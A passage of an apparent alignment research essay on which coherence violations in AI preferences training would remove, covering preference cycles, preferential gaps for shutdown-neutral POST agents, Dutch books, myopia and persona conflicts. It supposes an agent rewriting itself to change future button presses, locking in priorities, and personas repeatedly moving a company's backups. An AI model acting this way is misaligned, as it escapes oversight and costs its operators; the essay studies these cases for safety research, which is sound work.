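Training can reduce violations. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts, the forecasts also became more consistent, although the model wasn't trained for consistency. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy a program that updates its beliefs correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limiting Dutch books as a training objective for language models.

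Extra reasoning also reduces violations, as Tak and colleagues found for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it doesn't eliminate them. Paleka and colleagues (2025) tested whether forecasts of logically related events were consistent, and found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length. The evidence on scale is also mixed. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more coherent, but according to Andrews, later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found that much incoherence remained.

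Incoherence therefore causes measurable losses, and ordinary training already reduces some of it. But most of these studies test probability estimates or choices about money, where mistakes are easy to define. They provide much less evidence about a model's preferences over shutdown or power.

### Which violations would survive?

**Preference cycles** are most likely to disappear where an AI trades repeatedly, because it keeps taking the same loss. They could last much longer in judgments that never lead to a trade. For example, a model that ranks moral wrongs in a cycle loses nothing unless someone acts on the ranking.

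An agent can have preferential gaps without losing anything by them, so it has little reason to remove them itself. It might acquire them by imitating people, or because developers trained it to take a default action in unfamiliar situations. Training for coherence is a greater threat to the gaps. Suppose a POST agent sometimes chooses a short trajectory over a long one worth $2, and at other times chooses a long one worth $1 over the same short trajectory. It also prefers $2 to $1 when the lengths are equal. A test like Andrews's would count these choices as a cycle, and a penalty based on that test would push the agent towards a fixed preference about when it shuts down. Developers who want POST would have to exclude such choices from the test and check that training on other choices didn't have the same effect.

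**Violations of independence** can lose money, but only for an agent that plans badly. Suppose the woman with the million dollars holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a first draw succeeds, which has a two-in-three chance:

1. She pays $100 to swap it for a ticket that gives her a coin toss for $3 million if the same draw succeeds, because she prefers the bigger prize when nothing is certain.
2. If the draw succeeds, she pays another $100 to swap the coin toss for $1 million for sure.

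She ends up with what her first ticket would have paid, minus $100 or $200. She could avoid this by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, or by being resolute enough to refuse the second. A capable agent could therefore avoid the loss while still disliking uncertainty. Developers might want to preserve some of this caution. Andrews notes that the strictest of his tests also penalises a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people consider desirable in an AI facing real uncertainty.

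An AI can violate continuity without being exposed to a sure loss. For example, an AI that gives obedience absolute priority still ranks every plan consistently, so no series of trades is certain to leave it worse off. The pressure to satisfy continuity would come from its users, who would abandon an AI that gave up all useful work for a slightly higher chance of obeying.

Framing effects are easy to exploit but hard for an agent to notice, because it usually sees only one description at a time. If a model gives an event a 30% chance under one description and 40% under another, a bettor can buy a ticket from it for 30 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, then sell the ticket back for 40 cents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a search for Dutch books of this type. Developers can train on many descriptions of the same choice, as Andrews suggests, but they can't cover every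 wording that users will try.

Whoever controls the options can profit from **violations of option-set independence**. Suppose a diner prefers fish to chicken when steak is available, and chicken to fish when it isn't. A waiter could mention the steak, charge her to swap her chicken for fish, then say the steak has run out and charge her to swap back. An AI that negotiated with sellers would face this trick often enough to learn from it, but one that always saw the same options would have no reason to change.

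Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time inconsistency gives an agent a strong motive to lock in its present priorities. Locking them in would help with shutdown only if the agent already planned to comply.

Whether a more capable system stays **myopic** depends on its discount function. In the button test, a fully myopic agent wouldn't give up anything to stop itself pressing in later episodes, because it doesn't care about them. An exponential agent with γ = 0.05 also approves of its later presses, since it judges them the same way as the present one. A hyperbolic agent with k = 19 also presses now, but it gives the next episode a weight of 1/20 and the one after that 1/39. The next press gains 1 and then loses 10, so today the agent values it at 1/20 − 10/39, or about −0.2. It would give up as much as 0.2 now to rewrite itself so that it didn't press next time. The hyperbolic agent is therefore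 the most likely of the three to rewrite itself, though its first press made it look myopic. If a system only appears myopic because it forecasts poorly, that appearance could fade as its forecasts improve, without any rewriting.

Competition could push developers away from even fully myopic AIs, because companies want systems that can manage long projects, and one that ignored next month would be less useful to them. Training on approval, as in MONA, might produce AIs that make long-term plans without having long-term motives, but developers would have to keep using it even when other methods performed better.

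**Conflicts between personas** may last longest. Each persona can be coherent, so neither of the two that kept moving the company's backups would have anything to fix in its own preferences. The company pays for the moves and has a reason to complain, but the standard tests could miss the problem. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. A model could then earn a perfect score in every role even if its preferences changed from one role to the next.
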